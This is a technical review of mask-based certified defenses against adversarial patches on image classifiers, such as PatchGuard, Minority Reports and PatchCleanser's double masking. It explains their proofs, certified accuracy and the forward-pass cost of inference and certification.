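# Reducing Inference Passes in Mask-Based Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Patches

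## Patch attacks, certified accuracy and the cost of a forward pass

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose pixels an attacker chooses so that an image classifier gives the wrong label. The attack also works on physical objects. An attacker can print the patch as a sticker and put it on a road sign, so that photographs of the sign contain the patch. Many defenses stop the attacks their designers had in mind but fail once an attacker studies the defense. A certified defense comes with a mathematical proof that, on a given image, no patch up to a stated size can change the outcome. The strongest certified defenses blank out parts of the image with masks and compare the labels that the classifier gives to the masked copies. Each copy needs its own forward pass, which is one run of the neural network on one input. *PATCHCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) puts the computation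 of many certified defenses at 10 to 100 times that of an undefended classifier.

### The threat model

A threat model states exactly what the attacker may do. In the usual one for certified patch defenses, the attacker picks one square region, places it anywhere on the image and fills it with any pixel values at all. Pixels outside the square stay as they were. The attacker knows the defense in full, including the weights of the network, and acts at test time, on a finished model. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, write this with a grid r that has zeros inside the patch and ones elsewhere. From a clean image x, the attacker can make any image of the form

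r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ x′

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel, x′ is any image the attacker likes, and r ranges over all allowed positions of the square. The defender needs an upper estimate of the patch's size in advance, and a larger patch voids the guarantee.

The standard test uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes with 50,000 labelled validation images, at a resolution of 224 by 224 pixels. The patch is 32 by 32 pixels, about 2% of the image, and has 193 × 193 = 37,249 possible positions. *CertMask* (2025) still uses 2% patches to compare its defense with earlier ones. Work on other kinds of images uses the same attack model, with patches that cover a similar share of the image. For example, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) allows a 20 by 20 patch on a 128 by 128 picture of a sign,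 or 2.4% of the area.

### Clean accuracy and certified accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the defended model classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of labelled test images for which a certification procedure proves that the defended model gives the correct label under every patch in the threat model. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, because the threat model includes a patch that changes nothing. PatchCleanser reached 83.9% clean and 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image. If an image is classified correctly but not certified, the proof failed, and it is unknown whether a successful patch exists.

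A certified accuracy also means little without its threat model. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy was 66.4% for a square patch covering 1% of the pixels and 59.0% for one covering 3%. On samples of 500 images, it was 68.2% for the 1% square alone and 49.8% when Xiang and colleagues let the attacker use any rectangle covering up to 1% of the image.

The certification procedure computes these numbers from clean images and their true labels, without simulating an attack. If a mask covers the whole patch, the masked attacked image is identical to the masked clean image, as *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally. The classifier therefore gives the same prediction on both, whatever the patch contains, so checking a few dozen masks can replace testing a vast number of patches. The proof must still show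 that the defense picks the right answer when other masked copies leave the patch visible. Double masking, PatchCleanser's two-round procedure from 2021, is designed to ensure this.

Certified accuracy is thus a lower bound on accuracy against any attack in the threat model. Simulated attacks give only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, which can be loose. Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to a normally trained ResNet-50 and tested it with patches optimized separately for each image. It still classified 74.6% of the signs correctly, but only 4.8% were certified. They had optimized the patches against the bare network rather than the defense, so an attacker who knows the defense might do much better. The true worst-case accuracy lies between the two figures. Retraining the network on masked images raised certified accuracy to 60.0% and accuracy under attack to 85.7%, which made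 the gap between them much smaller.

### Recovery and detection

Certified defenses offer one of two guarantees, both defined in *PatchCensor* (2021). Recovery guarantees that the defense returns the correct label despite the patch. Detection guarantees only that it returns the correct label or raises an alert. *PatchGuard++* (2021) justifies detection, the weaker guarantee, with the example of a self-driving car that detects an attack and hands control back to the driver. *PatchCleanser* objects that an attacker can trigger the alert at will, so that the model never gives an answer, and that nobody can take over in a car without a driver.

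Detection is easier to certify than recovery, so its certified accuracy is higher. Using the same masks on ImageNet with a 2% patch, Xiang and colleagues measured certified accuracy of up to 74.3% for detection with Minority Reports and about 60% for recovery with PatchCleanser. These percentages measure different guarantees, so the higher one does not make Minority Reports the stronger defense.

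Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that "detection" has two definitions. Some defenses guarantee an alert whenever a patched image gets a label that differs from the truth. Others guarantee one only when the patch changes the label the classifier would give without it. The difference matters for images that the classifier already gets wrong. Suppose it mislabels an unpatched sign warning of a cliff, but the defense raises an alert. A patch could then suppress the alert and leave the wrong label in place. The second guarantee allows this because the label hasn't changed.

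### Inference cost and certification cost

The defense runs its inference algorithm on every image it receives in use, and the computation this requires determines whether the system can keep up with a camera. Researchers run a separate certification algorithm on labelled test images to measure the guarantee, normally before deployment. A shortcut in the certification algorithm therefore does not speed up the deployed system.

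Certification checks whether masked predictions are correct, so it needs the true label and cannot run on unlabelled images. Certified accuracy on a test set therefore estimates how often the guarantee will hold in use, but it does not show whether the guarantee holds for a particular new image.

Certifying an image can take far more forward passes than classifying it. In the traffic-sign study, certification requires correct predictions on all 666 masked copies of an image. Inference with the same defense takes at most 666 predictions, and only 36 when the first 36 masked copies agree, as they usually do on clean images if the classifier handles masks well. Saxena and colleagues evaluated 2,000 of their 12,630 test images, which comes to 1.3 million forward passes. The full set would have taken 8.4 million. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that certifying the whole ImageNet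 validation set with its own defense took 34 hours on a single RTX 3090 graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per image, compared with 38 to 40 hours for PatchCleanser. These certification times limit how many experiments a research group can run, but they don't affect users of the finished system.

MRCert is an exception to this division. It issues certificates during deployment, for unlabelled images that may already carry a patch, so some of the computation for certification must be done then. To do so, it checks combinations of three and four masks, and fewer images pass. In a comparison on clean ImageNet images, MRCert certified 39.5% against a 32 by 32 patch, while PatchCURE, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues built to save computation, certified 53.4% with its more limited guarantee.

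### Receptive fields and vision transformers

A neural network classifies an image by computing internal features, each a set of numbers that describes part of the image. The receptive field of a feature is the region of the input image that can influence it. Receptive fields grow with depth in a convolutional network because each layer combines neighbouring cells of the previous layer. With 3 by 3 filters that move one cell at a time, a first-layer feature depends on 3 by 3 pixels and a second-layer feature depends on 5 by 5.

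Receptive fields determine how far a patch's damage spreads. If the patch is p pixels wide, each receptive field is r pixels wide and neighbouring fields are s pixels apart, the patch can corrupt at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features along each axis, where the brackets mean rounding up. For a 32-pixel patch and the 5-pixel receptive fields just described, the limit is 36 features per axis. Small receptive fields contain the damage, but each feature then draws on very little of the image. In the PatchCURE paper, Xiang and colleagues measured 80.1% clean accuracy for an ordinary ResNet-50 and 67.3% for BagNet-17, a variant with receptive fields only 17 pixels wide.

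Vision transformers are at the other extreme. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design, and the most relevant version here is ViT-B/16. It cuts a 224 by 224 image into a 14 by 14 grid of squares, each 16 by 16 pixels, and represents each of the 196 squares by a token, a vector of 768 numbers. An extra class token collects the information for the final label. The tokens then pass through 12 layers, each with two steps. In the first, self-attention, every token takes in a weighted mixture of all the tokens, with weights that depend on their contents. Then a small network processes each token separately.

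Because attention is global, every token's receptive field is the whole image from the first layer on. A 32 by 32 patch covers 4 tokens if it lines up with the grid and can touch as many as 9 if it does not, so at least 187 tokens enter the network clean. After one attention step, however, even a single corrupted token can affect all the others.

A defense for an ordinary vision transformer therefore has to hide the patch before the first attention step. After that step, no token can be assumed clean, so running the network once and deleting the damaged tokens at the end would not work. Because the patch's location is unknown, the defense must try masks in many places, and each attempt requires another forward pass. (PatchCURE avoids this by restricting attention in the early layers.) Trying a separate 32 by 32 mask for every possible position would take 37,249 passes. PatchCleanser uses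 36 larger masks by default.

### What one forward pass costs

The PatchCURE paper gives a useful baseline for undefended networks, all timed on one NVIDIA RTX A4000, a workstation graphics card.

| Undefended network | Clean accuracy | Throughput (images per second) | Latency (milliseconds) | Operations per pass (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 83.7% | 191.7 | 7.5 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.1% | 295.5 | 11.8 | 4.1 |

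Throughput is the number of images the system classifies per second, measured here in batches of four and including data loading time. Latency is the time the system takes to process one input, with a batch size of one. At ViT-B's throughput, 36 passes take about a fifth of a second. The exhaustive approach's 37,249 passes would take more than three minutes for a single image.

Operation counts don't depend on the hardware, but they do depend on a counting convention. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) explains that multiplying two lists of n numbers and adding up the products takes 2n − 1 operations if multiplications and additions count separately, but n if a multiplication and the addition that follows count as one. The 17.6 billion for ViT-B must count them as one, because the network uses nearly all of its 86 million weights once for each of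 197 tokens, which alone takes about 17 billion multiplications. A paper that counts them separately would report roughly twice as many operations for the same network.

The table also shows that operation counts can be a poor predictor of speed. ResNet-50 needs less than a quarter of ViT-B's operations, yet its throughput is only about one and a half times as high, and its latency is worse. *The Framework Tax* (2023) identifies factors that the counts omit, such as how many operations the hardware can run in parallel, the time spent moving data, and the overhead of the software framework. ResNet-50's many layers have to run one after another, which is probably part of the reason it is slow on a single image. Xiang, Wu and colleagues likewise note that a defense with fewer operations can keep the user waiting longer than one with more, if its operations must run in sequence while the other's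 run in parallel.

Batch size also affects throughput. In a separate set of runs, ViT-B classified 113.4 images per second one at a time, 190.6 in batches of four and 199.9 in batches of 32. A single image does not keep the graphics card busy. PatchCleanser's throughput rose only from 2.0 to 2.1 images per second over the same range, presumably because the masked copies of one image already keep the card busy.

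*The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) warns that the ranking of two models can reverse when the efficiency metric changes, and that throughput depends on hardware and code as well as on the method. Speeds in images per second can therefore be compared fairly only when one group has timed all the defenses on the same machine. Operation counts are easier to compare across papers if they follow the same counting convention, but they predict running time poorly.

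## 2020 to 2021: one-pass defenses and voting defenses

Before double masking, recovery defenses lost much accuracy on ImageNet, and some also needed hundreds of forward passes per image. The first certified patch defense used interval bound propagation, which computes, layer by layer, the range of values each feature could take under any patch. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) reports 47.8% clean and 30.3% certified accuracy for this defense on CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. The defense did not scale to ImageNet. Better defenses followed within a year. Clipped BagNet, PatchGuard and BagCert classify an image in one forward pass through a network with small receptive fields. De-randomized smoothing and Minority Reports make many passes over partly hidden copies of the image.

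### How many features a patch can corrupt

The one-pass defenses rest on the earlier bound of ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ corrupted features per axis, for patch width p, receptive-field width r and spacing s. It follows from counting overlaps. Number the pixels from 0, and let feature i see pixels is to is + r − 1. A patch that starts at pixel a covers pixels a to a + p − 1. The two overlap exactly when

a − r + 1 ≤ is ≤ a + p − 1

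This range contains p + r − 1 whole numbers. Receptive fields start only at multiples of s, so at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ of them can start in the range. For example, if a patch is 4 pixels wide and the receptive fields are 3 pixels wide and start at pixels 0, 2, 4 and so on, the bound is ⌈6/2⌉ = 3. A patch on pixels 4 to 7 touches only the fields that start at 2, 4 and 6.

*PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) used BagNet-17, whose receptive fields are 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart. A 32-pixel patch can corrupt (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6 of its 26 features along each axis, or 36 of 676 in all. An ordinary ResNet-50 has receptive fields 483 pixels wide, more than twice the width of the image, so a patch can affect practically every feature.

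### Combining the features safely

Limiting the number of corrupted features is not enough. Each local feature yields a score for every class, and an ordinary network averages these scores over the image, so a few very large scores can decide the result. When Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the image, the share of wrong local predictions rose from 59.9% to 84.4%, but the network's overall prediction was wrong 99.9% of the time. The patches produced unusually large scores for the false label.

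*Clipped BagNet* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) dealt with this by passing each score u through tanh(0.05u − 1), which keeps it between −1 and 1. At worst, a corrupted feature gives −1 to the true class and 1 to a rival, so k corrupted features put the rival at most 2k ahead. The certificate therefore holds if the true class leads by more than 2k on the remaining features. For a 32-pixel patch on BagNet-17, that means a lead of more than 72 from 640 features. Few images have such a lead, so certified accuracy on ImageNet was 7.1%.

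PatchGuard deletes suspicious features instead of capping them. For each class, it sets negative scores to zero, slides a 6 by 6 window over the grid of features, and removes the window with the highest total. It then predicts the class with the highest remaining total.

To promote a false label, an attacker has to create high scores for it inside the corrupted window, which is the window of features that the patch can reach. PatchGuard removes the window with the highest total score for that label. The removed window may not be the corrupted one, but its total is at least as high, so the false label keeps no more than its clean total outside the corrupted window.

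The attacker can also erase the true label's evidence inside that window, after which PatchGuard removes a second window of genuine evidence. Certification therefore checks, for each of the 441 window positions, that the true class still wins after losing both windows. This is arithmetic on a single grid of scores and needs no further forward passes. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the whole defense took 16.6 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.1 for BagNet-17 alone.

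PatchGuard reached 54.6% clean and 26.0% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a 2% patch. Without extra training in which the true class's strongest window was hidden, certified accuracy was 13.3%. Most of the loss in clean accuracy came from the network's small receptive fields. Undefended, BagNet-17 scored 56.5%, almost 20 points below ResNet-50's 76.1%, while deleting features lowered accuracy by only about 2 more points. In the PatchCURE paper's later measurements, the gap between the two networks was 13 points. A sum of local scores doesn't account for how features such as an ear and a paw are arranged.

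Shrinking the receptive fields below 17 pixels did not help PatchGuard on ImageNette. It had 96.3% clean and 86.0% certified accuracy with 33-pixel fields, 95.0% and 86.7% with 17-pixel fields, and 91.8% and 82.8% with 9-pixel fields. Smaller fields bring little benefit because the patch itself is 32 pixels wide. By the formula, going from 17 to 9 pixels reduces the corrupted features per axis only from 6 to 5, and even one-pixel fields would leave 4.

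### Voting on strips of the image

De-randomized smoothing trains an ordinary network architecture to classify an image from a small visible piece. In Levine and Feizi's ImageNet version, each forward pass shows the network one vertical strip and blanks out the rest. The strip moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edge, so an image 299 pixels wide gives 299 strips. The network classifies each strip, and the label with the most votes wins. Levine and Feizi's earlier defense hid pixels at random, which took 10,000 to 100,000 passes and gave a guarantee that held only with high probability. De-randomized smoothing has few enough strips to try them all, so it needs no random sampling and its guarantee is exact.

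A patch p pixels wide touches p + b − 1 strips of width b, by the same count as before with a spacing of one pixel. All the other strips look exactly as they would without the patch, and the network votes on them as before. At worst, the true label y loses p + b − 1 votes and a rival gains as many. Writing n(c) for the number of votes for label c on the clean image, y is certain to win if

n(y) > n(c) + 2(p + b − 1) for every other label c

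Equality is enough if the defense breaks ties in favour of y. In the ImageNet experiment, the strips were 25 pixels wide and the patch was 42 pixels wide, again covering about 2% of the image. The patch could touch 66 of the 299 strips, so the true label needed a lead of about 132 votes, with each vote based on 8% of the image. Clean accuracy was 44.6% and certified accuracy was 13.9%.

The 299 passes make this slow. The PatchCleanser paper reports 4.74 seconds per ImageNet image, Levine and Feizi report 2.49 seconds of GPU time, and the PatchGuard paper reports only 0.39 seconds on ImageNette. Differences in hardware and input size may explain some of this spread. Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues describe feeding the network only the strip, which has a twelfth as many pixels as a full-size image with everything outside the strip blanked out. Versions of smoothing for vision transformers later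 used this saving systematically.

Vertical strips also defend poorly against wide, flat patches, which an attacker could use even though Xiang and colleagues and most others test square ones. On CIFAR-10, where the best strips were 4 pixels wide, a patch 24 pixels wide and 1 pixel high touches 27 of the 32 strips. The certificate would then require a lead of about 54 votes, which is impossible with only 32 strips. Metzen and Yatsura (2021), in *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers*, found that certified accuracy fell almost to zero for such shapes. Levine and Feizi also tried square blocks, which avoid the problem but have to move in two directions. That takes 1,024 passes on CIFAR-10 and would take 89,401 on a 299-pixel ImageNet image.

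### The same vote in one pass

Metzen and Yatsura's BagCert produces a whole grid of votes from small square regions in one forward pass. It uses a network with small receptive fields and turns every local score into a vote of 0 or 1.

BagCert also tightened the certificate. Let R be the largest number of votes that a patch can corrupt. Levine and Feizi's condition requires a total lead of more than 2R, because it assumes that all R corrupted votes favoured the true label before the attack. BagCert uses the actual votes instead. For each patch position, it counts the true label's lead among the votes that the patch cannot affect and requires this lead to exceed the number of votes that the patch can affect.

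Suppose the true label leads by 5 votes and the patch can corrupt 3. The older condition requires a lead of more than 6, so it is not met. But if the true label leads by only 1 among the three exposed votes, it leads by 4 among the rest. The attacker can turn the exposed votes into a deficit of at most 3, so the true label still wins by at least 1.

On ImageNet, the tighter condition raised certified accuracy from 18.9% to 22.9% for the same network. Certifying all 50,000 validation images took about 7 minutes. BagCert also certified at least 40% of CIFAR-10 images against rectangular patches with an area of 24 pixels, whatever their proportions.

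The comparison in the PatchCleanser paper shows how much defenses gained from extra inference passes at this stage. It uses patches that cover 2% of the image for ImageNet and 2.4% for CIFAR-10.

| Defense | Passes per ImageNet image | Milliseconds per ImageNet image | ImageNet clean | ImageNet certified | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped BagNet | 1 | 12.0 | 49.5% | 7.1% | 84.2% | 9.3% |
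| PatchGuard with BagNet | 1 | 44.2 | 54.6% | 26.0% | 83.9% | 47.3% |
| BagCert | 1 | 14.0 | 45.3% | 22.7% | 86.0% | 60.0% |
| De-randomized smoothing (strips) | 299 | 4,740 | 44.4% | 14.0% | 83.9% | 56.2% |

Voting on strips was far stronger than Clipped BagNet on both datasets, and stronger than PatchGuard with BagNet on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it was weaker than PatchGuard and took about 100 times as long. BagCert's code was not available, so its accuracy figures came directly from Metzen and Yatsura, and its time may have been measured on a different machine from the others. All four defenses stayed below 55% clean accuracy on ImageNet because they classify from small pieces of the picture.

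### Minority Reports

In *Minority Reports Defense*, McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020) reversed the smoothing approach by hiding a small piece of the image and showing the classifier the rest. This keeps nearly all the information, so the defense can use an ordinary classifier with large receptive fields. However, the classifier needs training on images with hidden squares, and the defense was extremely ineffective without it.

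For a 5 by 5 patch on CIFAR-10, the defense slides a 7 by 7 grey mask over the image one pixel at a time. This gives 26 × 26 = 676 masked copies, each of which needs a forward pass. The mask is two pixels wider than the patch, so three mask positions along each axis cover the patch completely. Wherever the patch is, it therefore cannot affect a 3 by 3 block of neighbouring predictions.

Each 3 by 3 block of predictions then casts one vote or abstains. For each label, the defense drops the lowest of the block's nine confidence values and averages the other eight. The block votes for a label if its average reaches a threshold, and abstains if no label's does. The defense returns a label if all the votes cast are for it, and raises an alert if there are votes for two or more labels.

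The certificate requires every block on the clean image to vote for the true label. If an attacker then adds a patch, the mask covers it in every prediction of at least one block, so that block still votes for the true label. The defense returns the true label if no other label receives a vote, and otherwise raises an alert. The attacker therefore cannot make it return a wrong label, even by controlling every prediction outside that block. The proof uses only the one-mask predictions that inference computes, so certification takes no more passes than classification.

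Lowering the threshold reduces abstentions, which makes images easier to certify, but it also lets stray errors on clean images become votes and trigger alerts. On CIFAR-10, McCoyd and colleagues obtained 92.4% clean and 43.8% certified accuracy at one setting, 90.6% and 62.1% at another, and 78.8% and 77.6% at a third. An alert on a clean image counts as an error in these figures.

Moving the mask one pixel at a time is impractical for larger images. McCoyd and colleagues propose moving a mask p + 3s pixels wide in strides of s pixels, so that nine mask positions still cover any patch, but they tested only small images. For a 32-pixel patch on a 224-pixel image, a stride of 16 would need 80-pixel masks and 100 passes. Each mask would hide 13% of the image, about six times the area of the patch.

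Minority Reports only detects attacks, because the votes do not show which label is true. McCoyd and colleagues give the example of a handwritten digit for which most blocks vote 3 and a small cluster votes 5. The image could be a 5 with a patch that turns most predictions into 3, or a clean 3 that the classifier misreads when the mask hides certain strokes. It was in fact a clean 3, but the votes fit both explanations, so the defense raises an alert and returns no label.

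## 2021: double masking and why its certificate needs every pair of masks

PatchCleanser begins much like Minority Reports, by classifying copies of the image that each have one square hidden. If the labels conflict, it adds a second round of masking to find the right one. Xiang and colleagues call this double masking. It works with any network architecture, including modern classifiers with large receptive fields. With ViT-B/16, its certified accuracy on ImageNet was 62.1%, higher than even the best clean accuracy of the earlier recovery defenses, 54.6%. It needs at least 36 forward passes to classify each image in use, and up to 666 to certify a test image.

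### The algorithm and its three exits

Double masking needs a covering mask set, meaning that for any patch in the threat model, at least one mask in the set hides it completely. Masks and patches are represented as grids with zeros inside the square and ones outside. For every allowed patch r, the set must contain a mask m with m[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j). The default set has n = 36 masks in a 6 by 6 arrangement. Against a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 64 pixels wide.

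The defense classifies an image as follows:

1. Run the classifier once under each mask, which gives n one-mask predictions. If they all agree, return the shared label.
2. Otherwise, take the most common label as the majority. Every mask that produced a different label is a disagreer. For each disagreer in turn, keep its mask on the image, add each of the n masks as a second mask, and run the classifier on the results. If all n two-mask predictions match the disagreer's label, return that label.
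3. If no disagreer passes this test, return the majority label.

Princeton CITP's *Toward Trustworthy Machine Learning* illustrates the procedure with a patched photograph of a dog. The masked copies are labeled "dog", "cat" or "fox". Suppose "cat" is the majority label. The mask that gives "dog" hides the patch, so adding a second mask only hides a little more of a clean picture, and the label stays the same. The defense returns "dog". The mask that gives "fox" leaves the patch visible. When a second mask hides the patch, the label changes, so the defense discards "fox".

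On clean images, all the one-mask predictions usually agree. If a mask hides something important and changes the predicted label, the defense returns the new label only if it stays the same under all 36 second masks. Few wrong labels pass this test, so the defense lowers clean accuracy only slightly. Xiang and colleagues measured 83.9% with the defense and 84.8% for the same network without it.

### Why two-mask correctness guarantees recovery

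Two-mask correctness means that the classifier f gives the true label y on the clean image x under every pair of masks:

f(x ⊙ m₁ ⊙ m₂) = y for all masks m₁ and m₂ in the set

Two-mask correctness includes the one-mask predictions, because the two masks may be the same. Xiang and colleagues proved that if the mask set is covering and an image has two-mask correctness, double masking returns y on every patched version of the image.

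The proof starts from a mask m\* that hides the whole patch. The defense doesn't know which mask this is, but a covering set always contains one. Any masked copy that includes m\* is identical to the same copy of the clean image, so the classifier labels it y. This has three consequences:

- In the first round, the prediction under m\* is y.
- In the second round, every disagreer gets at least one prediction of y, namely when the defense adds m\* as the second mask.
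- If m\* is itself a disagreer, all its two-mask predictions are y, because m\* stays on the image throughout.

No exit can then return a wrong label. If all the one-mask predictions agree, they agree on y, since the prediction under m\* is among them. A disagreer with a wrong label b cannot pass the test, because all n of its two-mask predictions would have to be b, and at least one is y. If the majority label is wrong, m\* is a disagreer and passes its test, so the defense returns y before it reaches the third exit.

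The proof does not require the default label to be the most common one, so any label from the first round could serve without weakening the guarantee. The majority label is still a sensible choice because it leaves the fewest disagreeing masks to test and is usually right on clean images.

The proof also doesn't depend on how the classifier works inside, which has made it easy to reuse. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) applies the same covering sets and pair checks to classifiers that assign several labels to one image. *CertVLA* (2026) adapts them to models that choose a robot's actions from camera images. It returns the action predicted under one mask only if that action is consistent with the predictions after adding each possible second mask.

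### Why one round of labels is not enough

No rule that uses only the labels predicted under one mask can always find the right label. Such a rule would make the second round unnecessary. Suppose the model predicts a under the first mask and b under every other mask. Two different situations can produce these predictions.

| | True label | Only mask that hides the patch | Prediction under mask 1 | Prediction under mask 2 | Predictions under masks 3 to n |
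|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | a | mask 1 | a (patch hidden) | b (attacker's choice) | b (attacker's choice) |
| Case B | b | mask 2 | a (attacker's choice) | b (patch hidden) | b (attacker's choice) |

This problem can occur even when the classifier labels both clean images correctly under any masks. The predicted labels under attack are the same in both cases, so any rule based on them gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one. Choosing the majority label fails in case A, and choosing the label that differs fails in case B. The prediction for the unmasked image doesn't help either, because the patch is visible and the attacker can choose that label too.

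This follows from the definitions alone, but it applies only to rules that use nothing but labels, and it assumes that the attacker can make the classifier output any label whenever part of the patch is visible. A proof that used more knowledge of the network could avoid this assumption. PatchGuard, for instance, recovers labels in one pass because small receptive fields limit how many features the patch can affect.

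The argument also needs two patch positions that no single mask hides together. If one mask hid both, the prediction under that mask would be a in case A and b in case B, and a rule could use it to distinguish the cases. Such positions always exist with square masks, because a square that hid patches in two opposite corners would have to cover the whole image.

The second round distinguishes case A from case B. When masks 1 and 2 are both applied, they cover the patch in either case, and the classifier predicts a in case A and b in case B. The same reasoning applies to any other two masks, which is why the proof involves every pair.

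If the classifier is right on the clean version of every image in a fixed collection of masked images, the true label y can be recovered from the predicted labels alone exactly when, for every two possible patch positions, at least one image hides both. If two positions lack such an image, the two cases above arise. Otherwise, the defense can find a position for which all the images that hide it have the same label, and return that label. The patch's real position qualifies, with label y. Any other position that qualifies shares an image with it, so it also has label y. The set of all mask pairs meets the condition because if mask i hides one position and mask j hides the other, the pair hides both.

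Detection needs only one round because it does not have to choose between the labels. The disagreement in the sequence a, b, b and so on is enough to raise an alert.

Voting defenses also recover the label from one round, but most of their inputs are clean. In Levine and Feizi's ImageNet experiment, the patch touched at most 66 of 299 strips, so the other 233 votes could outweigh it. With double masking's default masks, 35,344 of the 37,249 positions of a 32-pixel patch, or 95%, lie fully under exactly one mask. For those positions, the patch is at least partly visible in 35 of the 36 masked copies, so a majority vote would usually favour the attacker. In return, each copy shows the classifier 92% of the image, compared with 8% for a strip.

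### What one wrong pair allows

Two-mask correctness is demanding, since a single wrong prediction out of 666 loses the certificate. This strictness is justified because an attacker may be able to exploit a single wrong pair.

Suppose the true label is y, but the classifier predicts b on the clean image when masks 1 and 2 are both applied. The attacker places the patch where only mask 1 hides it and fills it so that the other 35 one-mask predictions are b. Only the prediction with mask 1 is then y. When the defense adds mask 2, the classifier predicts b, as it does on the clean image, because mask 1 hides the patch. The defense therefore discards y and returns b.

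The Princeton INSPIRE Research Group (2021) recommends essentially this attack for testing the defense in the notes to its PatchCleanser code, and expects it to be fairly easy. The attacker still has to find pixels that mislead the classifier in nearly all the masked copies, so an uncertified image is not necessarily vulnerable, but there is good reason to suspect that it is.

An experiment by Xiang and colleagues suggests the same thing, although their attack targeted the undefended network and did not use wrong pairs. On 1,000 ImageNet images, PatchCleanser still classified 77.2% correctly after an attack with 100 optimization steps at one random location, and 69.9% after an attack with 200 steps and ten locations. The certified accuracy on the same images was 63.6%, so strengthening even this indirect attack closed about half of the gap between 77.2% and the certified accuracy.

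Wrong pairs tend to occur where a mask hides the feature that distinguishes two classes. Saxena and colleagues measured this on traffic signs with a small convolutional network trained in the usual way. A mask at the border gave an error rate of about 3%, while each of the four central masks gave a rate between 50% and 59%. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look alike when the digits are hidden, and none of the 651 speed-limit signs in the test received a certificate.

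Xiang and colleagues found that ImageNet images with larger objects were generally easier to certify. Certified accuracy also varied by class, from 4% for Appenzellers, a dog breed, to 100% for African hunting dogs.

Training on partly hidden images reduces such errors. PatchCleanser's default training places two 128-pixel squares at random on each training image, a technique called Cutout. This raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 41.6% to 53.0% for ResNet-50, but only from 59.4% to 62.1% for ViT-B/16, which already handled hidden regions well. The training adds no forward passes at inference.

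### How many forward passes double masking takes

The number of passes at inference depends on how many of the one-mask predictions disagree with the majority.

| Procedure | Forward passes | With n = 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, all one-mask predictions agree | n | 36 |
| Inference, d disagreers | up to n + dn | up to 36 + 36d |
| Inference, worst case | n² | 1,296 |
| Inference, worst case with results stored and reused | n(n + 1)/2 | 666 |
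| Certification | up to n(n + 1)/2 | up to 666 |

In the worst case, all 36 one-mask predictions differ. One serves as the majority and the other 35 are disagreers, which makes 36 + 35 × 36 = 1,296 passes. Many of these passes are repeats, since applying two masks in either order gives the same image. The 630 different pairs and 36 single masks produce only 666 distinct images.

Every clean image with two-mask correctness takes exactly 36 passes, because all its one-mask predictions are correct and so agree. On ImageNet, that is at least 62.1% of the clean images. A typical successful attack on such an image raises the count to 72. The patch changes 35 of the one-mask predictions to the same false label, so only the remaining mask's prediction disagrees, and another 36 passes confirm it.

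An attacker could also try to slow the system down by provoking as many different labels as possible. The code from the Princeton INSPIRE Research Group limits this somewhat, because it drops a disagreer at the first prediction that does not match. The PatchCleanser paper also describes a variant called challenger masking, whose worst case grows only linearly with n, but it loses some clean accuracy.

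Measured times suggest that long second rounds are rare on clean images. Xiang and colleagues ran one image at a time on an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card and measured 672.4 milliseconds per image for PatchCleanser and 16.7 for the undefended ViT-B/16. The ratio is about 40, only slightly more than the 36 passes of the first round.

Certification has to check every pair of masks because it must hold for every patch, and the masks that will disagree are not known in advance. It can stop at the first wrong prediction, since one is enough to rule out a certificate. Stopping early saves at most 38% of the passes on ImageNet, because the 62.1% of images that are certified need all 666 checks.

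The published code computes the whole table of two-mask predictions without stopping early, then calculates both the clean and the certified accuracy from it. This takes 33.3 million forward passes for the 50,000 validation images. According to the group's notes, these passes take 16 to 17 hours on one graphics card with ResNet-50 and more than twice as long with ViT-B/16.

### Mask size and the number of masks

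Using fewer masks saves passes, but each mask must then be larger. The relation is easiest to see along one axis. Let the image be L pixels wide, the patch p and the mask m. A mask that starts at pixel t hides a patch that starts at pixel a exactly when

t ≤ a ≤ t + m − p

Each mask therefore takes care of m − p + 1 starting positions of the patch. If the masks start s pixels apart, they leave no gap as long as s ≤ m − p + 1, so the smallest safe mask is p + s − 1 pixels wide. The patch has L − p + 1 possible starting positions, which g masks have to share. This gives

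s = ⌈(L − p + 1)/g⌉ and m = p + s − 1

For example, a 2-pixel patch on a 6-pixel row has five possible positions. Five masks can each be 2 pixels wide, but with three masks the stride is ⌈5/3⌉ = 2 and each must be 3 pixels wide. These three masks start at pixels 0, 2 and 3, with the last shifted back from pixel 4 so that it ends at the edge of the image.

In two dimensions, the same calculation applies to each axis, and there are n = g² masks. For L = 224 and p = 32, the results are:

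| Masks per side (g) | Stride | Mask side (pixels) | Masks (n) | Image hidden by one mask | Most hidden by two masks | Distinct images to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97 | 128 | 4 | 33% | 63% | 10 |
| 3 | 65 | 96 | 9 | 18% | 37% | 45 |
| 6 | 33 | 64 | 36 | 8% | 16% | 666 |

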